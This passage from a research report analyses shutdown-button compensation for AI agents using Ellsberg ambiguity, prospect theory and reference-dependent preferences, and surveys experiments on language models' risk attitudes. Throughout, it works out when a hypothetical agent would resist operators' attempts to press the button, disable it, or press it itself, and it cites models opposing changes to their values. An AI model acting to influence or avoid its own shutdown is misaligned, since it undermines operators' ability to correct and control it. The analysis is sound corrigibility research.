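Al-Najjar and Weinstein think problems like these undermine the whole approach. If Ellsberg's choices are rational, they argue, economists must also accept behavior over time that almost nobody would defend. They work through several cases with the 120-ball urn and a maxmin player, for whom bets 1 and 3 are worth 3.33, bet 2 is worth 0 and bet 4 is worth 6.67.

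In the first case, the player can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. Paying the fee turns the choice between bets 1 and 2 into a choice between bets 3 and 4. If the fee is 3, a player who sticks to the best plan pays it and bets on red. If the fee is 4, the player doesn't pay and bets on black. If the ball isn't yellow, the player faces the same choice between black and red in both situations, but chooses based on whether they have already paid a fee.

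Players who don't stick to their plans fare no better. Suppose that a player can take bet 3 for free, or pay a small fee to choose between black and red after learning that the ball isn't yellow. The player pays, intending to bet on red and so to get bet 4. But after the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red could be as low as 0, while the chance of black is at least 1/3. The player therefore switches to black and ends up with bet 3 minus the fee. A player who foresaw the switch would pay not to learn whether the ball was yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange, since ambiguity aversion is supposed to come from a lack of information. They reject the comparison with a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because a player can change how they think about an urn, whereas a smoker can't reason away a craving.

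Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the player keep to the original plan by dropping any priors that would upset it. When the fee is 3, the player drops every possibility with fewer than 20 red balls. The player's beliefs about the urn then depend on what the player had planned to do, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that only facts should change beliefs.

Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, record that the paper drew replies from leading authors in the field. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler offer a different defense, questioning whether a single prior is always the rational choice. As Formenti summarizes their argument, some important decisions offer neither past frequencies nor any real symmetry from which to derive probabilities. Any single prior is then arbitrary to some extent, and it may be more rational to admit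 this than to pick one for the sake of consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

This defense gives a good reason to distrust a single prior, but it doesn't make paying for bet 3 seem any wiser. Both sides may be right, in which case an agent in a new situation has to choose between an arbitrary belief and a risk of inconsistency. A designer can't assume that training will lead an agent to choose as either side recommends.

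Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, people have reason to be wary of a bet at unknown odds, because whoever offers it may have tampered with them. An experimenter's urn gives no reason for such caution. But operators decide when to press a shutdown button, and their decision may depend on what the agent does, so an agent could be wary of an unknown press probability without making the same mistake.

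## Prospect theory: reference points and losses

The agents considered so far care about what they end up with. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. The compensation formula has no term for a reference point. If an agent judges outcomes in this way, the right payment depends on whether it sees shutdown as a gain, a loss or an exchange. (All figures for the button are again original to this report.)

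### The value and weighting functions

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory to use rank-dependent weights, and called the result cumulative prospect theory. An outcome x, measured from the reference point, has the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for a loss

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. The weighting function is

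w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The agent applies the rank-dependent formula to gains and losses separately, counting gains from the best downward and losses from the worst upward, and adds the two results. The function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

All four numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. Most students avoided risk when a gain was likely and sought it when a loss was likely. With small probabilities they did the reverse, and 22 of the 25 showed all four tendencies. Loss aversion was clearest in gambles that mixed gains and losses. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

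In the running example, w(0.5) is about 0.42 for gains. If the agent's reference point is zero, continuing has a certainty equivalent of 100 · 0.42^(1/0.88), or about 37.4. The students' median for the same gamble was $36. A payment of 37.4 makes the branches equal, but an agent that reduces the two stages to one lottery is still not quite indifferent to the probability of a press. When that probability is 0.5, it values its situation at about 36.1 rather than 37.4.

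### Gains, losses and exchanges

The figure of 37.4 assumes that the agent measures outcomes from zero, so any payoff is a gain. Suppose instead that it expects to succeed and measures outcomes from 100. Continuing is then an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, which is as bad as a sure loss of about 40.8. Shutdown with a payment of c is a sure loss of 100 − c, so the agent is indifferent when c is about 59.2. The final amounts are the same as before, but the agent now takes risks to avoid a loss.

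Prospect theory doesn't determine which reference point an agent will use. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a framing phase, in which people form a picture of the options, and a valuation phase, which the formulas describe. They admit that "no formal theory of framing is available."

An agent could also regard the 50 it expects from continuing as something it already has. Continuing then counts as no change, while a press counts as losing 50 and gaining the compensation. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, distinguished two ways of valuing such a pair. A person can add the amounts and value the total, v(x + y), or value each amount separately and add the values, v(x) + v(y).

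For simplicity, let value be linear apart from the loss weight of 2.25. If the agent codes the loss of 50 and a payment of 50 together, the total is 0, and 50 is the right compensation. If it codes them separately, the loss is worth −112.5 and the payment 50, which leaves −62.5. The payment would have to be 112.5 to make up for the loss. (With the exponent of 0.88 it would have to be about 126.)

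| How the agent sees shutdown | Payment that makes the branches equal |
|---|---|
| A gain, measured from nothing | 37.4 |
| A sure loss, measured from full success | 59.2 |
| An expected 50 and a payment, coded together | 50 |
| An expected 50 and a payment, coded separately | 112.5 |

Thaler thought that people prefer to set a loss against a larger gain. He asked 87 students to compare a man who won $100 in a lottery and had to pay $80 for a damaged rug with a man who simply won $20. Of these students, 61 thought the second man was happier and 22 thought the first was. People can't always choose to combine a loss with a gain, though. In another of Thaler's examples, a man receives the $300 bonus he expected and a week later has to return $50. Thaler expects this man, who can hardly avoid seeing the $50 as a loss, to be more upset than one who expected $300 and received $250. Similarly,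 an agent that is paid some time after shutdown has interrupted its work might still see the interruption as a loss.

Thaler adds that people often can't combine outcomes of different kinds. For example, winning $100 doesn't cancel a toothache. An agent's normal utility function might concern finishing a building, while its compensation is extra reward. If the agent treats these as different kinds, it will code them separately even though the designers have put them on one scale. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) note that wording can also matter, because people may find a negative outcome more or less acceptable depending on whether they see it as a cost or as an uncompensated loss. Experiments have found framing effects in language models too, so an operator's choice of words could change the compensation an agent needs.

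### A one percent chance of a press

Operators will probably press the button rarely, and the weighting function departs furthest from the probabilities for rare events. For losses, w(0.01) is about 0.04. Suppose the agent sees a press as a loss of 50 and ignores the compensation. An agent that maximized expected payoff would give up at most 0.50 to remove a 1% chance of a press. With linear value and a weight of 0.04, the prospect-theory agent would give up nearly 2 if it also sees what it gives up as a loss. If it sees that only as a smaller gain, the loss weight applies only to the press, and the figure rises to about 4.5.

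The exponent of 0.88 reduces the figure of 2 to about 1.3. The experiment gives some idea of how far to trust this. The students treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to one of $14, whereas the formulas give $5.1 and $10.2. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it. An agent like this might therefore go to some trouble over a remote chance that the button is pressed, or never think about the button.

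A one-percentage-point reduction in the press probability matters much less to the agent in the middle of the range. Lowering the probability from 41% to 40% reduces the weight of the loss by about 0.006, less than a sixth of the effect of lowering it from 1% to zero. An agent may have more reason, per percentage point, to disable a button that its operators almost never use than one they use often.

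Compensation doesn't remove the problem, because the agent also overweights a small chance of being paid, and by a different amount than a small chance of a loss. For gains, w(0.01) is about 0.055. If the agent codes the loss and the payment separately, a payment of 112.5 offsets the loss when the press is certain but is too high when the press is unlikely. At a 1% chance, the payment adds 6.2 and the loss subtracts 4.5, so the agent prefers the risk of a press to no risk.

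| Press probability | Payment that offsets the loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81 |
| 10% | 103 |
| 50% | 121 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 100% | 112.5 |

The designers would have to track the press probability, as they did for agent B. If the agent codes the two together, a payment of 50 leaves no gain or loss to weight, so the press probability does not matter.

### Expectations as the reference point

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that a person's reference point is what they recently expected. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 would feel a loss, even if they are richer than before. Most earlier experiments had seemed to show that the reference point is what people already have, but Kőszegi and Rabin reply that people in those experiments plausibly expected to keep what they had.

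Their model adds ordinary utility to a separate term for gains and losses. For modest amounts of money, one can write it as

u(x | r) = x + μ(x − r)

where r is the reference point. In the figures below, μ leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by 2.25. If the agent expected a lottery, it compares each outcome with everything it might have got, weighted by the probabilities. An agent that expected the coin toss and receives 50 has half a gain of 50 and half a loss of 50.

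Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* illustrates the effect with a person who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of having to pay $100. If she expected to pay nothing, she refuses the insurance, because a sure loss of $55 is unattractive when she might lose nothing. If she expected to pay the $55, paying it does not count as a loss. Going uninsured would then give her an equal chance of losing another $45 or saving $55, so with a typical degree of loss aversion she buys the insurance. The paper also cites a study of the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants turned down better offers after a run of bad news, as if they were still comparing the offers with what they had earlier hoped to win.

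Announcing the compensation for a button press can change the amount needed. An agent that expects to continue values the coin toss at 50 + 25 − 56.25 = 18.75. It also values a sure 50 at 18.75, so a payment of 50 makes it indifferent. Now suppose the designers announce a shutdown with a payment of 50, and the agent comes to expect it. The payment is then neither a gain nor a loss, so the agent values it at the full 50, while it still values continuing at 18.75. The agent now prefers the press. To make an agent that expects a certain shutdown indifferent, the designers would have to announce a payment of about 38.1.

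If the agent expects a press with probability q, the payment that makes the branches equal is about

50 − 11.9q

This resembles the payment for agent B, but here q is what the agent expected some time ago. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that reference points lag behind beliefs. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will believe it at once and still feel a loss. An announcement just before the press would therefore have little effect on the reference point, and a payment based on the agent's current beliefs could be wrong.

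When the agent's expectations are fixed, its preferences are linear in probability, so the right payment makes it indifferent to an unexpected chance to change the press probability. When it plans ahead, however, its plan becomes the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if the agent will want to carry it out once it expects to. If the agent can choose whether to shut down and the payment is between 38.1 and 50, continuing and shutting down are both personal equilibria, so the agent will do whichever it expected to do. Kőszegi and Rabin found the same thing for a shopper who will buy shoes at a certain price if she expected to, but not otherwise.

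They assume that a person picks the best plan she will carry out, which here is to shut down. An agent that could commit long in advance would choose shutdown for any payment above 18.75, because it values a certain payment in full and dislikes living with the risk of disappointment. A payment of 18.75 would make the two commitments equally good, but this agent would then value an even chance of a press at only about 10.9, so it would want the matter settled, as agent B did.

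If continuing paid 50 for certain, these complications would disappear. Kőszegi and Rabin show that when every option is certain and the person picks her best plan, she maximizes ordinary utility, so a payment of 50 would be right. But a shutdown button always adds some uncertainty. Their model is also of little use for rare presses, because they assume undistorted probabilities for simplicity and accept that this gives wrong predictions about insurance against unlikely losses.

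### The gap between accepting and paying

An agent that codes the two amounts separately demands 112.5 to give up an expected 50. If it had expected shutdown and the payment, it would count each unit it handed back as a loss and would pay only 50/2.25, about 22.2, to continue. Economists call the 112.5 its willingness to accept and the 22.2 its willingness to pay. People generally demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to acquire it, a gap Thaler named the endowment effect.

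The gap seems to help the designers. Suppose the agent takes the current press probability as its reference point, leaves probabilities undistorted and would get a payment of 50. If it raised the probability by ten percentage points, it would gain a tenth of the payment and lose a tenth of the 50 from continuing, for a total of 5 − 2.25 × 5 = −6.25. Lowering the probability by ten points also comes to −6.25, because the agent would gain a tenth of the 50 from continuing and lose a tenth of the payment. It therefore neither causes nor prevents a press, even when doing so takes no resources. The same is true for any payment between 22.2 and 112.5, so the designers could misjudge the payment by a large amount without giving the agent a reason to act.

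The agent would also be less likely to disable the button for an unrelated benefit. An exactly indifferent agent would disable it for any gain, however small. But if the press probability is 0.1, this agent would need a gain of more than 6.25, because disabling the button removes its chance of receiving compensation.

But this inertia looks like behavioral indifference only while nobody else is changing the probability of a press. Operators sometimes need to change it, and the agent will accept a loss to keep it where it is. If they walk toward the button and raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an agent that still measures from 0.1 faces a drop in value of 25 and would accept a loss of up to 11.1 to stop them, making a press less likely. If they changed their minds and the probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, an agent measuring from 0.5 would accept the same loss to bring it back up. An expected-utility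 maximizer with a payment of 50 would accept no loss in either case.

For the coin toss, the size of the gap depends on how the agent compares one uncertain prospect with another. *Third-Generation Prospect Theory* (Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, 2008) extends prospect theory to uncertain reference points and predicts that people will ask more for a lottery than they would pay for it. An earlier model of Sugden's compares outcomes state by state, so an agent that sells the toss counts a loss if the toss would have won and a gain if it would have lost. With linear value and a loss weight of 2.25, the agent would ask for 69.2 and pay 30.8. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, it would ask for 50 and pay 38.1. Kőszegi and Rabin think Sugden's model implies that people are implausibly fond of risk when they can exchange an expected lottery for a sure amount. Either gap allows the designers less room for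 error than the one between 22.2 and 112.5.

Reframing can remove the inertia altogether. Suppose the payment is 60. An agent that codes the loss and the payment separately does nothing about the button. If somebody points out that a press leaves it 10 better off overall, and it starts to code the two together, it has a reason to cause a press. If the payment is 40, a press leaves it 10 worse off overall, and coding the two together gives it a reason to prevent one. In both cases the overall effect follows from what the agent already knows, so an agent that reasons carefully about its situation could work it out unaided.

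Experience could have the same effect. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that merchants don't regard the goods they sell as losses, because they expected to sell them. They cite a field experiment by John List in which inexperienced sports-card collectors showed the endowment effect, but the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant in experienced collectors. An agent that operators regularly shut down and compensate might likewise come to treat the exchange as routine. Its inertia would then fade, and an error in the payment that once made no difference would start to affect what it does about the button.

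## Experiments on language models' choices under risk

The right compensation depends on what kind of agent the designers have, so it matters which of these agents a language model resembles. Researchers have put many lotteries to language models, and much of what they report is risk aversion, which expected utility permits. A model that takes a sure 40 over the coin toss between 100 and 0 may simply be like agent A, to which the original proof still applies. To show a violation, an experimenter needs a set of choices that no single utility function could produce, like the pairs that Allais published. (All figures for the button are again original to this report.)

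### Comparing a lottery with its outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested expected utility most directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and asking for a one-letter answer. They estimated each outcome's utility from the answers, inferring a large gap in utility between two outcomes when a model nearly always chose the same one and a small gap when it chose each about half the time.

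The researchers also used the models' choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, and compared each estimate with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some lotteries were explicit, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others were implicit, so the model had to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average utility of a win by each possible Democratic candidate, weighted by how likely that candidate is to be the winner. For both kinds, the average error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as the measure of scale. The correlation between score and error was −0.68 for implicit lotteries.

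This is good evidence that more capable models come closer to maximizing expected utility, but a model can show an error in this test without violating the axioms. Choices between sure outcomes reveal only the order of those outcomes, so the differences in their utility have to be estimated from how consistently the model chooses one over another. An agent could satisfy all four axioms, and so maximize expected utility, even if these estimates don't match the utilities that explain its choices under risk.

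A model with a small average error can also make large errors at particular probabilities. It could value a 50% chance correctly and still give a 1% chance four times its proper weight. Errors about small chances matter more than most for a button that operators rarely press.

The results don't show how newer models behave. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before and were prompted to answer with a letter and no reasoning, whereas many later models reason at length before they answer. The error might have kept falling with scale or levelled off above zero.

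In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 simple processes in which a starting situation leads to a good or a bad ending. One start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and another a 20% chance. Larger models valued the starting situations roughly as the chances and endings implied, but not when the researchers used unrealistic chances. They infer that the models' values depend partly on real-world cause and effect. If so, a model told that the press probability is one half might keep using its own estimate.

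### Risk aversion across generations

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), working with the research organization Rethink Priorities, tested newer models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. One of their gambles is a smaller version of the running example, in which the model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They offered each model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated its certainty equivalent from the point at which it switched from the gamble to the sure amount.

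Mikaelson and colleagues ran this test on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfectly risk neutral, although the gamble pays 10 on average, presumably because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 appears to switch at about 9.5.

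The trend was less regular in smaller models. The smallest series became more cautious for a time, falling from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, but at GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

None of this violates expected utility. GPT-4.1's answer fits an agent with the utility function x^0.71, but it fits equally well an agent with linear utility that assigns a weight of 0.38 to an even chance of winning. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because it uses only even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that unlikely but extreme outcomes may matter most for safety. They also say that they have not separated a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional units of a good.

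They then took four leading models and reworded the question in 37 ways that kept its content, and in 31 ways that added a true or irrelevant remark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 did. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the researchers swapped the order of the options, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether they presented the eleven choices together or separately. (The discussion of these figures calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but the figures measure variation, so it is the least stable of the four.)

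Sensitivity to order is inconsistent not only with expected utility but also with rank-dependent utility, betweenness theories and maxmin, which all rank lotteries the same way regardless of the order in which they are listed. A shift of 1.46 tokens, scaled up to the running example, would change the right payment by about 7.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they tend to calculate each option's expected payoff and choose the option with the larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol did this almost regardless of what the payoff was, even when a scenario included legal or moral constraints. Opus 5 was more risk averse, and its choices depended more on the subject. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and very often refused to choose. An experimenter can't calculate a certainty equivalent from refusals. If the refusals reflect a real lack of preference, the model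 violates completeness, and the designers can't set a payment that makes the two branches equally good.

### Gain and loss frames

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether prospect theory describes the choices of GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, one of which reasoned at length before answering. He wrote three civilian scenarios and three international crises, and translated one of the crises into French. In each scenario, the model chose among a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. One version of each scenario presented the points as gains, and the other presented them as losses that the model could prevent. Each model answered each version 25 times.

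The table gives the share of answers, across all five models, that chose the safe option.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

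The models took more risks when the championship game, the border dispute and the maritime crisis were framed as losses, as prospect theory predicts. They took fewer risks when the career scenario was framed as a loss, and the framing made little difference in the merger and trade scenarios. Payne concludes that the models learned human habits of judgment from language, and that the subject of a scenario determines which habit appears.

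The biggest shift is compatible with expected utility. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team trails by 15 points. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe for a small lead when the score is tied and to gamble when far behind. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason when it chose the riskiest play, though none of the options could make up 15 points, so the gamble was unlikely to help. The two career versions also start from different positions, one in a declining industry with layoffs and the other in a growing field. An agent that is more cautious when it has less, like agent A, would play safe in the declining industry.

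The crises are harder to explain this way. In both versions of the border dispute, a rival state has occupied the same territory, and the options have the same chances of securing the same amounts of it. But the loss version adds a warning that the territory could be lost for good, which a model might treat as information.

All three options are worth 0.5 points on average, so a model that maximizes expected points may choose any of them in either version. To find a violation, Payne would have had to make one option slightly worse and test whether the wording could still lead a model to choose it.

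Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problems in mathematical notation instead of words, 200 times each. o3 answered that the options were equally good all 200 times, and GPT-4o did so 196 times. Payne takes this to mean that the bias comes entirely from the wording. But in the reasoning he quotes, o3 takes a linear value function as given, and any agent with that function has to be indifferent between the options. The result shows that the models can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they have no attitude to risk. When Payne required them to pick one option, both models picked the safe one in every valid answer, for gains and losses alike.

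### Ties between a sure amount and a gamble

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. They ran each model as 30 separate participants. The choices showed the same preference for certainty.

Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, followed expected value closely, taking the gamble on at least 94% of trials when it was worth more than the sure amount and on at most 10% when it was worth less. When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same, most models chose the sure amount, taking the gamble on 11% to 38% of trials. The choices of two older or weaker models depended less on the numbers. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when it was worth less, and Llama 4 Maverick usually declined it whether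 it was worth more or less.

A model that maximizes expected utility can choose the sure amount when the options have equal expected value. It might have a slightly concave utility function, in which case a payment of 50 for shutdown would be a little too high. Or it might have linear utility and use certainty to break ties, as o3 did in another answer that Payne quotes.

This result is awkward for the shutdown button, because compensation is meant to create a tie. Suppose a model maximizes its expected payoff, breaks ties in favor of certainty and would receive 50 for a press. Its expected payoff is 50 at every press probability, but only a certain press gives it a sure 50. It would therefore make a press certain whenever it could do so without sacrificing anything. The model meets the definition of behavioral indifference because it would sacrifice nothing to cause a press, but it would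 still press its own button when it could.

Judging by Payne's scenarios, when a model's options are equally good, an operator might also change its choice just by describing shutdown as a loss to prevent or a gain to secure. Carey left open what an exactly indifferent system would do, and for language models the answer may depend on the prompt.

### Loss aversion, feelings and prices

Strong loss aversion could make an agent somewhat inclined to leave the button alone, so errors in the payment would matter less. Marks and Vollberg found little sign of it. Their estimates of the weight on losses ran from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. Prospect theory still fitted best for eight of the nine models, partly because it could capture their preference for sure amounts. This doesn't show that the models violate expected utility, because prospect theory with a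 fixed reference point and undistorted probabilities is expected utility with a kink in the utility function at zero.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When a model rated outcomes one at a time, even small sums often got ratings near the top or bottom of the scale. The fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean the ratings rose in proportion to the money. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes together, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the bias towards gains disappeared or reversed.

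These ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did. Designers who used them to set the compensation could get the amount badly wrong. An exponent of 0.2 would imply a payment of about 3 for giving up the coin toss between 100 and 0, while 0.98 would imply about 49.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, reached a similar conclusion about losses in tests of open models, most of them small. They offered the models even-odds gambles between a gain and a loss, each from $5 to $14. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it weighed gains and losses about equally. For several models that did not reason first, the fitted equation implied that a bigger possible loss made them more willing to gamble. Tak and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not understood the task. Even a precise estimate of loss aversion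 from such answers has no useful meaning.

Tak and colleagues also found the reverse of the endowment effect in every model they tested. On average, Qwen3-4B asked $5.17 to sell items such as mugs and notebooks but offered $7.89 to buy them. These prices are hard to reconcile with any stable preference, because somebody could buy a mug from the model at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. The researchers wondered whether the model was treating the seller as someone who wanted to get rid of the item. They presented it instead as an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy, but the selling price stayed well below the buying price. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to ask a fair price instead of a good one. Designers shouldn't rely on an endowment effect to protect them from errors in the payment.

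### Unknown odds and induced emotion

In their test of ambiguity aversion, Tak and colleagues described two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. A red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B seemed to be an exception, since it chose each urn about equally often. But the researchers found that its choices mostly depended on the order in which the prompt listed the urns. They had randomized that order, so the model's failure to engage with the question looked like a neutral attitude to ambiguity.

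The result for the other models suggests ambiguity aversion but doesn't establish it, because only red wins in this test. Ellsberg's players preferred the known urn whichever color they bet on. An expected utility maximizer would also choose the known urn here if it believed the unknown urn probably held slightly more black balls than red. If it thought red and black were equally likely, it would be indifferent between the two bets.

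The test also measures how often a model chooses the known urn, but not how much of the prize it would give up to do so. A model that always chose the known urn might be willing to give up only a cent, or as much as a third of the prize. A shutdown payment would be very close to 50 in the first case and far below it in the second.

Tak and colleagues next tried to change the models' choices by inducing emotions. They either told a model to pretend to feel an emotion or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations. The model then chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize. The gamble's expected value was up to 15% above or below the sure amount. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value when it reasoned first. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled. When prompted to feel anger, it gambled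 more, even when the gamble's expected value was below the sure amount. Changing the activations had smaller and more gradual effects, which were closer to the effects of emotions in people but less reliable.

The two methods could have opposite effects. Prompting Qwen3-4B to feel sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, while changing its activations towards sadness made it choose that urn less often. Studies of people have found that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion.

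Under the fear prompt, the fitted probability weights resembled agent B's: even a high chance of winning received a low weight. Every gamble in this test paid one prize or nothing, so the choices can't distinguish agent B from agent A and don't establish a violation of expected utility. Tak and colleagues fitted both a weighting function and a utility function, and found that the fear prompt changed both.

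Either way, a payment that makes a model indifferent in a neutral state could fail to do so after a frightening prompt. If the model would reject a gamble worth 15% more than a sure amount, its certainty equivalent for the coin toss is below 43.5. A payment of 50 would then give it a reason to prefer that the button be pressed.

### Reasoning and training stage

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the models that reasoned before answering did so more often. To test completeness, they checked whether a model kept its answer when they swapped the options. To test continuity, they had the model choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and changed the odds in steps of five percentage points to see whether the model switched only once.

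The independence test provides little evidence about the models' own preferences. The prompt instructed them to maximize their monetary gain, so passing shows that a model can follow an instruction. In one example, the first option gives a 33% chance of $10 and a 67% chance of $30, and the second replaces the $30 with $20. Agent B would pass this test as easily as agent A, because the first option pays at least as much whatever happens.

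Payne, by contrast, found no consistent difference between models that reasoned at length and models that did not. The two findings are compatible because the options in Tak and colleagues' gambles had different expected values, so a model that calculated them had a reason to choose one. In Payne's scenarios the expected values were equal, and calculating them gave a model no reason to prefer one option. He reports that o3 calculated the expected values in about 85% of its decisions in the military scenarios, but it still responded to the wording.

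A model's written reasoning doesn't always predict its answer either. Tak and colleagues report a case in which Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models at different stages of training. They had six models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choose between pairs of randomly generated lotteries, and fitted a wide range of utility functions, including prospect theory's, to the choices. They then checked how well the best of these functions predicted held-out choices.

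| Model | Training | Best fit | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | Constant relative risk aversion | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Constant relative risk aversion | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Mathematics | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Reasoning | SAHA | 60.1% |

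The constant relative risk aversion family includes agent A's square-root utility function. Epstein–Zin utility comes from economic models of choice over time, and SAHA is a more flexible family. Prospect theory was the best fit for most of Marks and Vollberg's models but for none of Wang and colleagues' six. The two studies used different models and lotteries, and most of Wang and colleagues' models are older than Marks and Vollberg's. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat either fit as a stable fact about language models in general.

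Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier researchers interpreted a fitted utility function without checking whether it predicted the model's choices. The base models' choices were hard to predict, but this doesn't prove that they violated expected utility, since a model that often answers at random would also be hard to predict. The same caution applies to the claim that models trained with human feedback depart further from standard theories. The only two models in the table that are neither base nor instruction-tuned specialize in mathematics and reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that reasoning models often got stuck without giving a final answer.

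Further training can change a model's attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues trained each model on choices that followed one of six target functions, including one from prospect theory. With their better training method, the models' choices matched the target's in 85% to 98% of new cases. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt had no such effect. On a questionnaire about several kinds of risk, the training mostly changed answers about money, with smaller changes in answers about health, ethics and social life.

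Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both leading models of 2026, yet one is noticeably risk averse and the other almost risk neutral. This suggests that risk attitude depends on training as well as scale, so designers can't infer the right payment from how capable their model is.

### Allais choices and shutdown lotteries

None of these experiments was designed to test the Allais choices. Even-odds gambles can't reproduce them, and a prompt that tells the model to maximize its gain removes the preference the test is meant to reveal. A fair test would state no goal and use new numbers, because Allais's own examples are famous enough for a model to recognize. Payne wrote new scenarios for this reason, but in one answer o3 still identified the value function as prospect theory's.

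No known experiment offers a model a lottery in which its own shutdown is a possible outcome. Mikaelson and colleagues list payoffs in money, game tokens, GPU cores and changes to a model's activations that affect its helpfulness. Some of these payoffs go to the model itself, but receiving fewer GPU cores is not the same as being shut down.

The closest experiment is a test of corrigibility by Mazeika and colleagues. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked and described a future in which its preference was reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals when the original difference in utility was large. The test concerns changes to a model's values and includes no press probability or payment, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist intervention. But it suggests that a model may care about changes to itself, so a model that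 is risk neutral about tokens might not be risk neutral about shutdown.

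## Measuring a language model's risk attitude to set the compensation

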